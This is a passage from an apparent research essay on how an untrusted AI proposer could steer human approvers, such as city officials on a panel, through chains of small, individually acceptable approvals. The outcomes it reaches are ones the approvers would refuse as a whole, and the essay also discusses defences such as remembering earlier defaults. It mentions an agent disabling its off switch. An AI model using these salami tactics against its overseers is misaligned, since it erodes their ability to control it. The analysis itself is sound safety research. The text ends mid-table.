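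The proposer can also get w without intermediate steps. In another equilibrium of the same game, it asks for w in the first round and the panel approves, although every official prefers the current z. The panel does so because a refusal would lead to x, which two of the officials like less than w. If w were the only proposal the panel would ever see, every official would vote against it.

By the theorem, w is the outcome in every equilibrium, from every default, if there are at least three rounds. The theorem assumes that everyone knows everyone's rankings, that each official votes as if their vote decided the matter, and that the last round is known. The last assumption matters because the proposer is much weaker when the panel can reconsider without limit. The proposer wins both when voters have no foresight and when they have perfect foresight. Ali and colleagues don't prove a result for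 voters who look only partway ahead, but they suspect that the outcome depends on the kind of partial foresight and on how it varies among the voters.

### What makes a set of choices manipulable

The proposer's success in the example depends on what Ali and colleagues call manipulability. A set of choices is *manipulable* if, for every policy other than the proposer's favourite, there is another policy that both the proposer and a majority strictly prefer. Until it reaches its favourite, the proposer can therefore always find an improvement that will pass. If there are $m$ possible policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, it gets its favourite within $m - 1$ rounds.

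The condition is also necessary. Suppose a policy $b$ isn't the proposer's favourite, but the proposer and a majority cannot agree on any improvement to it. If $b$ is the default, voters can keep it, however many rounds there are, by refusing any proposal that leads to something the proposer likes better.

Such a policy can also stop the proposer at other starting points. Suppose all three officials rank x first, and rank the other budgets in the orders w y z, y z w and z w y. The proposer still wants w most and x second, and the default is still z. If the proposer could bind itself to propose w, then y, and nothing else, it would get w, because refusing w would lead to y, and two of the three officials prefer w to y. But a proposer that decides each round what to offer would offer x in the last round, because it prefers x to y and x would pass. The officials know this, so they refuse w and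 wait for x. Ali and colleagues use a similar case to show that a proposer may do worse without the power to commit.

A classical safeguard against agenda manipulation does not cover this case. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) restates the standard result that a committee is immune to such manipulation if and only if one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Here x does, but the result concerns agendas that include x, and the proposer succeeds with the binding agenda of w and y by leaving x out.

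Anesi and Yu also found that this immunity has a drawback. They consider a committee that learns about policies by trying them, and an interest group that can force its preferred policy through once. In an ordinary committee, forcing an early trial could backfire, because what the members learn from it might turn them towards another policy. In a committee that is immune to agenda manipulation, it never reduces the number of times the committee will have used the group's policy by any later date.

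### Why three dimensions are enough

Ali and colleagues prove that manipulability almost always holds when policies can vary continuously in three or more dimensions and each party prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal. With a short list of options, it may or may not hold.

The proof is geometric. Suppose the budget has separate lines for parks, roads and libraries, so that each budget is a point in space. For any budget $b$ other than the proposer's ideal, consider the plane through $b$ at right angles to the line from $b$ to that ideal.

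A short sideways step within this plane barely increases the budget's distance from the proposer's ideal. If the ideal is $10 million away, a step of $100,000 adds only about $500 to that distance. Halving the step cuts the added distance to about a quarter.

The next task is to find a sideways step that a majority wants. Each official's favourite point in the plane is the one closest to their ideal budget. A line through $b$ and one official's favourite point contains at most one other official's favourite point, because the theorem assumes that no four ideal points, counting the proposer's, lie in a common plane.

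On a panel of five, that leaves at least three officials off the line, and at least two of them are on the same side. Moving the budget a short step to that side brings it closer to what both want. Angling the step slightly towards the favourite point of the official on the line wins that official's vote too, for a majority of three out of five.

Finally, the proposer moves the new budget slightly towards its own ideal. This move only has to make up for the proposer's tiny loss from the sideways step, so it can be small enough to keep the support of all three officials. The proposer and a majority then both prefer the resulting budget to $b$.

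With fewer dimensions, the argument can fail. If the only question is how much to spend on parks, the proposer and a majority can't agree to move away from any figure between the proposer's ideal and the median voter's. With two dimensions, manipulability fails whenever the proposer's ideal lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideals. McKelvey's chains exist in two dimensions, so a proposer needs more dimensions to beat farsighted voters than to beat short-sighted ones. A city budget has far more than three lines, and a proposer with a narrower question can attach other matters to it.

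Agreement among the voters gives little protection against the proposer. Given enough rounds, the proposer gets its ideal, or something as close to it as it likes, even if the voters' ideals are close together, the default lies among them and the proposer's ideal is far away. A city therefore can't make a panel safe just by appointing like-minded officials.

### How the voting rule matters

The proposer's job is easier still when it can move money from one member to others. Suppose each of three officials speaks for a department that has $30 million, and the AI wants the money for a project of its own. Two approvals are enough. Amounts are in millions:

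| | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 | Project | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| After first vote | 0 | 31 | 31 | 28 | 2 and 3 |
| After second vote | 1 | 0 | 32 | 57 | 1 and 3 |
| After third vote | 2 | 1 | 0 | 87 | 1 and 2 |

In each vote the proposer takes everything from one department and gives the other two $1 million each. Short-sighted officials approve every step. Ali and colleagues prove that farsighted officials do no better, losing the whole $90 million in three rounds.

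Their result covers any "distribution problem", roughly a situation in which something scarce can be taken from any one member and shared among everyone else. If a panel has $n$ members and a proposal needs $q$ approvals, with $q$ less than $n$, the proposer gets everything it wants within

$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{n-q} \right\rceil$$

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. The proposer needs to please only $q$ members at a time, which leaves $n - q$ to take from.

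| Members | Approvals needed | Rounds that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 |

If a rule requires no more than a two-thirds majority, the proposer can lead the group anywhere in three rounds. Stricter quotas require more rounds, which is a weak defence if the proposer loses nothing by making more proposals. The proof assumes that a member who is indifferent between two outcomes always breaks that tie the same way. If members are inconsistent, the proposer may achieve less.

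The result fails if any member has a veto. That member can keep the default by refusing every proposal, as a single official can, and so never has to accept an outcome they consider worse. Requiring unanimity gives every member this protection, but it also lets one member of a nine-person panel block a change that would help the other eight.

A veto protects only the person who holds it. If official 3 had a veto in the three-department example, the first two votes could go as before, since official 3 gains from both. Departments 1 and 2 would then have $1 million between them, and the project would have $57 million.

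A higher quota can also help the proposer if the proposer decides which option it protects. In *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, Barberà and Gerber (2017) studied an agenda setter who controls only the order of the options. In their model, an earlier option needs a quota of $q$ votes to beat a later one, so later options have an advantage. Under a unanimity rule, the setter can put its favourite last, and it wins if even one member prefers it to the remaining rival.

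Barberà and Gerber found that simple majority rule makes the order irrelevant for the widest range of voter preferences. When the order matters, no single quota always limits the agenda setter's choice of outcomes the most, and sometimes a quota below half does. Unanimity therefore protects a panel of checkers only if the proposer doesn't set the default.

### How many votes it takes

McKelvey's theorem guarantees a chain of votes but doesn't give its length. Feld and colleagues show that the length depends on how far the voters are from having an unbeaten point. They measure this by the radius of the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. The yolk's centre is a kind of middle of the electorate. If the radius is zero, the centre is unbeaten and no proposer can move the outcome further from it than the default already is.

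For a yolk of radius $r$ and a default at distance $d$ from its centre, $k$ votes can take the outcome no further from the centre than

$$d + 2kr .$$

Suppose the default is $2 million from the centre and the proposer wants a budget $20 million from the centre. The proposer needs at least nine votes if the radius is $1 million, and at least ninety if it is $0.1 million. The real number is usually higher, because a path that comes close to the bound has to jump back and forth across the map, farther each time.

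A rule against large changes makes it even harder to move the default outward. Feld and colleagues calculate the effect when the radius is 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 away from the current default. When the default is 2 from the centre, the rule has no effect, and one vote can still move the default 2 further out. At 10 from the centre, one vote can move it at most 0.58 further out, and at 30 only 0.2.

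A proposer can move the outcome towards the centre more easily. It needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the centre than the default, whether or not the voters are farsighted. The yolk limits a proposer with extreme aims much more than one that wants to choose among moderate outcomes.

Farsighted voters who know the agenda in advance do better, since the outcome can be no further out than $d + 4r$, however many votes there are. This limit doesn't hold for a proposer who adapts. The limit on each vote still does, because a chain of majority votes would also reach whatever Ali and colleagues' proposer obtains in the same number of rounds. Near-agreement on the panel therefore slows such a proposer down but doesn't stop it.

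How much the delay matters depends on how long each vote takes. Feld and colleagues treat very long agendas as impractical, which is reasonable for a legislature. But the kind of AI agent that Baum and colleagues describe handles dozens of items an hour, so it could get through ninety proposals in a few hours, though a panel that read them all would need longer.

Small panels are more exposed than large electorates. If three officials' ideals form an equilateral triangle, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside it, and each ideal is only two radii from the centre. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be much smaller relative to the spread of opinion when there are many voters. Even with three officials, the bound somewhat overstates how quickly the proposer can move the group. Moving from the centre of the triangle to a point just under four radii away takes at least three votes,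 while the formula would allow two.

### Evidence from clubs, laboratories and online votes

A flying club's majority vote on its choice of aircraft was an early test of whether agendas affect what real people choose. Levine and Plott (1975) reported the vote and several series of laboratory experiments in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. Levine and Plott argued that the way an agenda groups options for adoption or elimination is a major influence on what a group chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model mathematically.

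The version published three years later, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, was more cautious and said that the exact principles behind the effect had not yet been identified. Because the club was a single case and the researchers had a stake in its decision, the experiments are important support. But dividing a list of options into groups is different from offering one change after another to a moving default, so this work is stronger evidence for the broad claim that agendas affect decisions than for McKelvey's chains.

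Later experiments looked at how people respond to someone who controls the agenda. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a series of proposals one at a time. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals. Chairs who controlled the sequence arranged it to their own advantage, and the other members did little to punish them. One reason was that chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. The series was known in advance, so the experiment doesn't test a proposer who adapts.

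People may not notice that they are being steered. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob studied a designer who shapes group decisions through subcommittees, chairs and voting rules. The designer could move the decisions towards its own preferences, and game theory predicted the results accurately, yet the participants thought the procedure was fair. If panels of checkers react the same way, a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that no one was steering them.

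Ali and colleagues cite research from outside the laboratory showing that congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with authority over procedure. This fits their theorem, but chairs may be influential for other reasons, such as expertise or seniority.

Much more evidence comes from online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on the platform Snapshot between 2020 and 2023. A proposal's author writes the choices, orders them and may also vote, usually in public view. A choice in first place received 7.7 percentage points more of the voting power than a similar choice in second place. A choice the author voted for received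 58.8 points more than a similar choice the author didn't vote for.

Some of that advantage comes from the author's own tokens. Among proposals where both the author and other people voted, Balietti and colleagues found that leaving out the author's votes reduced the advantage from 45.6 to 29.7 points. Authors don't seem to be joining a side that is already winning, because in proposals with at least ten voters, 83.5 percent of them voted before half of the others had. But they may have known from earlier discussion what would pass, and unpopular ideas may never have reached a ballot, so the figures don't prove that authors changed anyone's mind.

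This study varies the order of choices on a single ballot, which voters can read in full before deciding, so it isn't direct evidence about chains of votes. Its results do suggest how order and authority work together. Excluding the author's own votes, the author's choice had an advantage of 42.4 points when listed first and 17.6 points when listed lower down. The overall advantage was about half as large in the biggest financial organisations, where more is at stake and more people take part. Balietti and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that voters who haven't studied a proposal follow its author. In McKelvey's theorem and the work that followed it, voters judge every option by their own ranking, and the proposer needs a cycle to exploit. But a panel that defers to the proposer can end up with a budget it would have refused on a closer reading, even if its members' preferences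 contain no cycle.

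## When can a single checker approve its way to something it would refuse outright?

A panel can end up below its default because a different majority approves each step. A single official can also end up below the default through a series of approvals. The guarantee for one gatekeeper assumed that approval means "at least as good as what we have now", but in practice it often means less. The official may not have noticed any harm, may have thought it too small to quarrel over, may have been unable to say which option was better, or may have measured the harm against the wrong starting point.

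### Harms below a threshold

Suppose the official gives each proposal a harm score and refuses only those that score above 1. The AI proposes thirty changes that score 0.9 each, and the official approves them all. If the harms add up, the total is 27, even though the official would have refused a single proposal that scored 2.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce worked out the logic of such thresholds in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). He argued that because people can't tell very similar options apart, someone can be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, without being indifferent between x and z, as economists usually assumed they would be. His example, quoted in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), has 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube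 more, up to five cubes in the last. Someone who likes one cube and dislikes five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last.

Luce called preferences of this kind a *semiorder*. Suzuki builds on a theorem by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, which shows that any semiorder on a finite set of options amounts to a score $u$ and a threshold $\delta$:

$$x \succ y \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u(x) > u(y) + \delta .$$

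An official with such preferences, who approves anything that isn't noticeably worse than the current budget, may lose up to $\delta$ with each approval. After $T$ approvals, all that the official can be sure of is

$$u(x_T) \ge u(x_0) - T\delta .$$

The same official would refuse any single proposal that lowered the score by more than $\delta$. But a proposer who can split a large loss into small enough pieces can get it approved, given enough proposals.

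An official can close this gap by approving only noticeable improvements. In a semiorder, "noticeably better" is transitive even though "not noticeably different" isn't, so a chain of noticeable improvements always ends with a better budget than it started with. But this official would refuse thirty changes that each improved the budget by 0.9, even though together they would be worth 27 to the city.

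Some officials can measure small harms but ignore them as a matter of policy, for instance because the city reviews only changes above a certain sum. They could keep a running total of these harms. The problem is harder when an official notices no harm at any step, because there is then nothing to add up.

### The self-torturer

Insisting on a clear improvement at every step doesn't always help. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a person who prefers each step to the one before and still ends up in agony. In the version in Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, she wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, at first too weak to feel. She gets $100,000 each time she chooses to turn it up one setting, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so she takes the money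 every time. At the top setting the pain is unbearable, and she would give back all the money to return to the first.

The coffee drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but the self-torturer strictly prefers the next setting because of the money, so one person's preferences form a cycle. A city official could have similar preferences. Suppose the central library opens for eight hours a day, and the AI proposes closing it five minutes earlier to save $20,000 a year. The official thinks no reader will mind, and approves. After 96 such approvals the library never opens and the city saves $1.92 million a year, but the official would never have agreed to close the library for that sum.

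Philosophers disagree about whether the self-torturer makes a mistake at any particular step. In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) argue that Quinn's reasoning is flawed. They would give her a trial period in which she tries the settings in different orders and describes the pain each time. She describes the top and bottom settings differently, so how often she uses each description must change between some adjacent settings. She might call one setting moderately painful 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent, which is evidence that the next setting hurts slightly more on average. Once she counts this small expected pain, $100,000 will fail to make up for it at some step, and she should stop there. The library official could likewise survey readers under many different closing times and find a small rise in complaints that no single comparison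 would reveal.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how she feels now, not about a statistic on how she would describe that feeling on other occasions. They add that the puzzle doesn't require steps too small to feel, since most people would also accept a slight but noticeable pain for $100,000. Arntzenius and McCarthy answer that each further payment is worth less to her than the last, so even a slight pain will eventually outweigh the next payment. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may reach that point only after she is worse off than at the start, and that larger payments would delay it further.

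Better measurement doesn't help if every step is identical. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. On the orthodox theory, a smoker with stable preferences must either accept every cigarette or refuse every one, yet it seems rational to smoke a few and then quit. An official faces the same problem if each update to the water system's software saves some money and carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a serious outage. After 1,000 updates, the chance of at least one outage is about 63 percent. The official may think each update is worth its risk but still be unwilling to accept the combined risk.

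Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Writing a book takes many hours of work, but no particular hour is essential, so an author can fail to finish without making any decision that was wrong in itself. In the same way, the self-torturer has to stop at an acceptable setting, and she may stop at any of the many that qualify, even though the next one looks better. They contrast her with an amnesiac who has forgotten the earlier steps and has no reason to expect further ones. He takes the money every time, and seems rational even when he ends in agony.

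A memoryless gatekeeper is in the same position as the amnesiac. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, an auditor who examined its approvals one at a time would find no error and would have to look at the whole series. If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, there is a first bad approval, but finding it may take more data than a city has.

The philosopher Michael Bratman recommends deciding in advance to stop at, say, the twenty-fifth setting and keeping to that plan, because anyone who abandons it will probably continue to the last setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that someone who stops at the twenty-sixth setting instead has more money and a tolerable level of pain, so it's hard to see what she did wrong. This is a fair objection to the plan as a theory of rationality, but it has less force against a plan used as a safeguard. A city can check whether an official kept to a rule that the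 library opens at least six hours a day more easily than it can check whether an official is going to stop at some acceptable point, and an untrusted proposer will keep asking until the official stops agreeing.

### When refusing is costly

An official may know exactly how harmful a proposal is, dislike it and still approve it, because refusing would also hurt them. van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) model this in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, a study of consensus in which a proposal passes unless someone vetoes it. In one version, two members take turns to propose. If a proposal with "bite" $x$ passes, the proposer gains $x$ and the other member loses $x$. If the other member vetoes it, they lose $c$. When the members' behaviour doesn't depend on past rounds, they let through any demand up to $c$, so the proposer asks for $c$ in every round and gets it.

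Since the two members take turns, each soon recovers what it has lost, but an official who only responds does not. Suppose each refusal costs the city $5,000 in staff time for meetings and written reasons. The AI can then get approval for thirty changes that each do $5,000 of harm, or $150,000 in all, even though the official would have spent $5,000 to refuse them as a package.

The arithmetic is the same as for a threshold, but this official has overlooked nothing. Refusing the thirty changes one by one would also have cost $150,000. A single gatekeeper's protection depended on being able to keep the default by refusing every proposal, but here each refusal costs $5,000. A proposer that can ask as often as it likes can therefore do damage even through proposals that are refused.

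A gatekeeper can concede more when it fears losing future agreement. In the same model, suppose a veto would end all meaningful agreement between the two members. If a veto means a loss of 0.5 and each member gives the next round 0.8 times the weight of the current one, a member will let through demands of up to 0.9. But the threat is credible only if something restricts what the members can propose. Otherwise, the next proposer after a veto would do better by making a modest demand that passes than by carrying out the threat, and the members may settle on demands of 0.5 instead.

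van Elteren and Kleshnina looked for traces of such behaviour in the records of the Antarctic Treaty, under which each of the governing states present at a meeting can block a substantive decision. They classified 366 working papers submitted since 1991. Of the 276 that proposed to revise an existing arrangement, 220, or 80 percent, led to an adopted decision at the same meeting. Only 38 percent of proposals for new arrangements did. After adjustment for the period, the type of site and the route by which a proposal reached the agenda, the gap was 28 percentage points rather than 42, with a 95 percent interval from 17 to 41.

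Small additional demands slipping under each state's limit would produce that pattern, but it could also arise without any steering. The treaty's rules require regular reviews of many management plans, so some revisions are routine, while new proposals may be broader or set precedents. Revisions also concern subjects on which the states have already agreed, because only a plan that once passed can be revised. Much of the gap may also arise because new proposals take longer to produce a decision. Among proposals with enough follow-up, 97 percent of revisions and 83 percent of new proposals had produced a decision within two meetings. Under two other ways of matching the records, the adjusted difference could be zero.

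Evidence of steering would have to show that a series of revisions led to an arrangement that some state would have blocked if it had been proposed all at once. The records don't contain the states' preferences, and the comparison doesn't measure the combined effect of successive revisions. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), which covers the same meetings, found that only 41 of 1,595 working papers (2.6 percent) ended in recorded non-agreement. Since objections often go unrecorded, that figure can't show how often states used or threatened a veto.

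Individual cases suggest that a state can accept a narrow measure without being led to accept a broad one. In 2025 China co-proposed a revised plan for the emperor penguin colony at Amanda Bay, which passed, but it continued to oppose special protection for the species. Splitting a proposal into smaller ones doesn't always help the proposer. In a long dispute over a marine protected area off East Antarctica, Russia, one of the objectors, asked for three separate proposals.

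### When the official cannot compare two options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* lists incommensurable alternatives among the situations that can lead people to make a series of decisions that serve their larger concerns badly. Two approvals can be enough, as in the earlier example of an official who swaps a park for a clinic and then the clinic for a smaller park.

Suppose the original plan is a ten-acre park on an empty site (A+). The AI first proposes replacing it with the clinic (B), then replacing the clinic with an eight-acre park (A). The official can't rank the clinic against either park, so he approves both changes, although he would have refused to go from A+ to A directly.

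The official isn't indifferent between the clinic and the eight-acre park. If the two were equally good, adding two acres would make the park better than the clinic, but the official still can't choose between the clinic and the ten-acre park.

A perceptual threshold can produce the same pattern, but two approvals can then lose at most $2\delta$, while there is no such limit when the official can't compare the options. If the official can't rank the clinic against any park between two acres and twenty, two approvals can exchange a twenty-acre park first for the clinic and then for a two-acre park. The hardest options to compare are therefore the most useful to a proposer who wants to move far in a few steps.

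The official could refuse any change that isn't clearly at least as good as the current plan. But then the city would be stuck with whichever plan came first, the park or the clinic.

A less restrictive remedy is never to accept something worse than an option already given up. The official keeps a record of every earlier default and approves $x_t$ only if

$$\text{there is no } s < t \ \text{ with } \ x_s \succ x_t .$$

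After the switch to the clinic, the record contains the ten-acre park. The official refuses the eight-acre park because it is worse than the ten-acre park, even though it isn't clearly worse than the clinic. With this rule, the final outcome is never worse than the original default, and the official would have approved that outcome as a single proposal, so steering in the strict sense is impossible.

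This guarantee requires the official to remember only $x_0$ and the current default. A longer record also protects improvements made along the way. Suppose the AI first enlarges the planned park from ten acres to fourteen, then replaces it with the clinic, and then proposes an eleven-acre park. An official who remembers only the ten-acre plan may approve this last proposal, but would refuse it if they also remembered the fourteen-acre plan.

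The rule also works when the checker ignores harms below a threshold. An official who refuses only harms above 1 would refuse the second change in the series of thirty, since it would leave the budget 1.8 below its starting point. The self-torturer would refuse the first setting that she likes less than some earlier one, though she may find it hard to tell which setting that is. The rule doesn't help when refusals are costly, because the official still has to pay for each one.

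One objection is that the past shouldn't matter. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why it should be relevant how the self-torturer reached a setting if the value of her options doesn't depend on it. Two officials with the same preferences could face the same choice between the clinic and the eight-acre park and decide differently, only because one of them remembers a larger park that is no longer on offer. Letting the past matter in this way looks odd in a theory of rational choice, but it does little harm as a precaution against an untrusted proposer, because an official who can't rank the two options has no clear reason to regret keeping the clinic.

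The rule can do damage if something other than an approval changes the default. If the clinic's funding collapses and the site will otherwise stay empty, the eight-acre park is clearly better than the default, but the rule still forbids it because it is worse than the original plan. The city could add an exception for anything clearly better than the current default. If the official's clear preferences are transitive, this exception makes no difference as long as only approvals change the default. A plan that was better than the clinic but worse than the ten-acre park would imply that the clinic was also worse than the ten-acre park, so the official would have refused the clinic. The exception becomes dangerous if the AI can make the funding collapse, because the AI could then use it to get the eight-acre park approved.

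Memory also leaves the proposer a lot of freedom. If the official can't rank a clinic, a school and a bus depot against the park or against one another, the AI can still choose whichever it likes best and get it approved. Nobody can say that the official ended up with something worse.

### Harm compared with what?

An official who judges proposals by their harm also needs a *baseline*, the state against which to measure it. Researchers who study side effects in AI agents have compared several. They want an agent to complete its task without unnecessary damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

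$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}) .$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, $d$ measures how far the new state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose the quality of a city's services starts at 100. The official approves thirty changes that each lower it by 0.9, and a rise in fuel prices lowers it by another 5, so it ends at 68.

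| Baseline | Compares the final 68 with | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100, the level before the first approval | 32 |
| Inaction | 95, the level if the city had approved nothing | 27 |
| Stepwise inaction | 68.9, the level if the city had refused only the last change | 0.9 |

Using the starting state as the baseline makes the official blame the AI for the effect of fuel prices. It can also hide a loss. If a national grant had raised quality by 30 instead, services would have ended at 103, and a comparison with the saved copy would not have shown the loss of 27.

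Under this baseline, a trained agent may prevent changes unrelated to its task. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task was to reach a certain square. Eating the dish is irreversible, so it would count as a departure from the starting state. With two of the three measures of deviation tested, the agent took the dish off the belt.

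The inaction baseline gives the right answer in the table, but only if the official knows what would have happened without any approvals. Krakovna and colleagues could give their agents a perfect model of a small grid world, but no city has such a model of itself. This baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

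An official could make a similar mistake by comparing the result of each proposal with a city that had never approved any. Suppose the city built a flood wall on the AI's advice, and the AI now proposes to demolish it to save on maintenance. The official would see no harm in the demolition, because the city used for comparison has no wall either.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to avoid this problem. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from the current state. Demolishing the wall now counts as harm, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi and the vase problems.

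This baseline can work for training an agent but fail for a gatekeeper, because everything already approved becomes part of it. An agent in training receives a penalty at every step, so thirty harms of 0.9 add up to a penalty of 27. An official who can only approve or refuse, and who refuses only harms above 1, would approve all thirty because each is judged separately.

A stepwise comparison can also miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. Similarly, a freeze on roof repairs does no visible harm on the day the official approves it, and when the roof leaks three years later, the leak is already part of the baseline.

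Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can disable its off switch shortly before it would shut down. The penalty for disabling it is 1 if only the next step is compared. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be 250 at the setting they used for most of their experiments. Turner's and Krakovna's teams therefore project both courses of action into the future, which again requires a model of what will happen.

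Looking ahead also creates a problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise baseline that looks ahead penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that encourages an agent to undo the means it used, such as opening a door, but not the purpose of its task, such as rescuing a vase. They found that no existing baseline does both.

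A checker that measures harm against doing nothing can miss it when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a car on a winding road would crash without steering, an agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would spill in the crash too. If a city's libraries must close unless the city passes a budget by 30 June, almost any library budget looks harmless compared with refusal. The baseline then gives the proposer the same advantage as a bad default in the setter model. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) treats the baseline as what happens by default rather than as a safe course of action, and leaves open how to choose it. If an untrusted proposer chooses the baseline, it can pick one bad enough to make its own proposals look harmless.

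## How can acceptable parts make an unacceptable whole?

A series of approvals can also go wrong when no single proposal does any harm. In the Eastside example, suppose closing the library branch or cutting the bus route alone is worth +1 to the city, but doing both is worth −10.

| | Bus runs | Bus cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Branch open** | 0 | +1 |
| **Branch closed** | +1 | −10 |

An official who judges the bus cut by itself counts a gain of 1 and approves it, but one who knows that the branch has closed counts a loss of 11, from +1 to −10, and refuses it.

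### Separable preferences

Preferences are *separable* if what someone wants on each matter stays the same whatever happens on the others. Lang and Xia, in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, give the formal definition. Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for two possible decisions on matter $i$, and $x_{-i}$ and $y_{-i}$ for two possible sets of decisions on everything else. Preferences are separable if, for every matter and all such decisions,

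$$(x_i, x_{-i}) \succ (y_i, x_{-i}) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (x_i, y_{-i}) \succ (y_i, y_{-i}) .$$

The Eastside preferences fail this test because cutting the bus is an improvement while the branch is open but a disaster once the branch has closed.

Under separability, whether a change improves the budget does not depend on what else the city has approved. Even an official with no memory of earlier proposals would then never make the budget worse, as long as they judged each new proposal correctly by itself.

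It is hard to say how often real preferences are separable. Three yes-or-no decisions have eight possible outcomes, and only 384 of the 40,320 possible rankings without ties are separable. But people don't pick their rankings at random. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) cites research that found voters' preferences separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare for families with children. Lang and Xia expect separability to fail when money is involved, since voters usually have a limit on what they will pay in total. In a city budget, for example, each approved expense leaves less for the next.

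An official whose preferences aren't separable is still safe if they consider each proposal together with everything already in place. Splitting the Eastside plan therefore works only if the official has forgotten the first approval, can't see how the second proposal interacts with it, or finds the second too hard to refuse by then.

### Judging the parts separately

Dividing decisions among officials can have the same effect as forgetting earlier decisions. If a library official rules on the branch and a transport official rules on the bus, neither may ever consider both. Voters in a referendum with several questions face a similar problem even if they remember everything, because they must answer each question before they know which of the other measures will pass.

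Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, studied what happens when such voters have nonseparable preferences. In an example of theirs, applied here to a city, three officials vote at the same moment on a clinic, a pool and a library extension:

| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official 1** | Clinic and pool | Clinic and library | Pool and library |
| **Official 2** | Clinic and library | Pool and library | Clinic and pool |
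| **Official 3** | Pool and library | Clinic and pool | Clinic and library |

All three officials prefer any pair of projects to any single project, and any single project to building nothing. They rank building all three projects last, perhaps because the city can't afford it. If each official votes for the two projects in their favourite pair, every project gets two votes and passes, so the city gets the outcome that every official ranks last.

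The problem disappears if the officials vote on one project at a time and hear each result before the next vote. They all approve the first project, all approve the second and all refuse the third. The proposer still has some influence, because the city builds whichever two projects the proposer puts forward first.

Lacy and Niou found that voting on one issue at a time prevents a group from choosing an outcome that would lose to every alternative, or one that everybody likes less than every alternative. It can still produce outcomes nearly as bad. In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang assumed that voters know one another's preferences and foresee every later vote. Ten yes-or-no issues have 1,024 possible outcomes, and for some preferences of 201 or more voters, the group picks one that every voter ranks among their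 seven worst. Everyone would prefer any of 969 others. Some preferences lead to a result of this sort whatever the order of the issues. These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show how common they are.

The simultaneous votes in the clinic example also illustrate what political scientists call the paradox of multiple elections, in which the winning combination gets fewer votes than any other, or ties for the fewest. Two officials voted for each project, but nobody voted for all three. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker found a real instance in the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who voted on 28 statewide propositions in 1990. None of them chose the combination that won in the county, which is not surprising given 268 million possible combinations. The result for three environmental bond issues is more informative, because fewer than 6 percent of voters chose the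 winning combination of yes, no and yes, while 26 percent voted for all three bonds and 25 percent against all three.

Ballots record only what each voter chose, so they can't show whether voters disliked the combination they got. A compromise that is nobody's favourite may still be acceptable to most people.

For a panel, even separable preferences aren't enough. Suppose five officials consider the three projects equally important, and what each wants on one project doesn't depend on the others:

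| | Clinic | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
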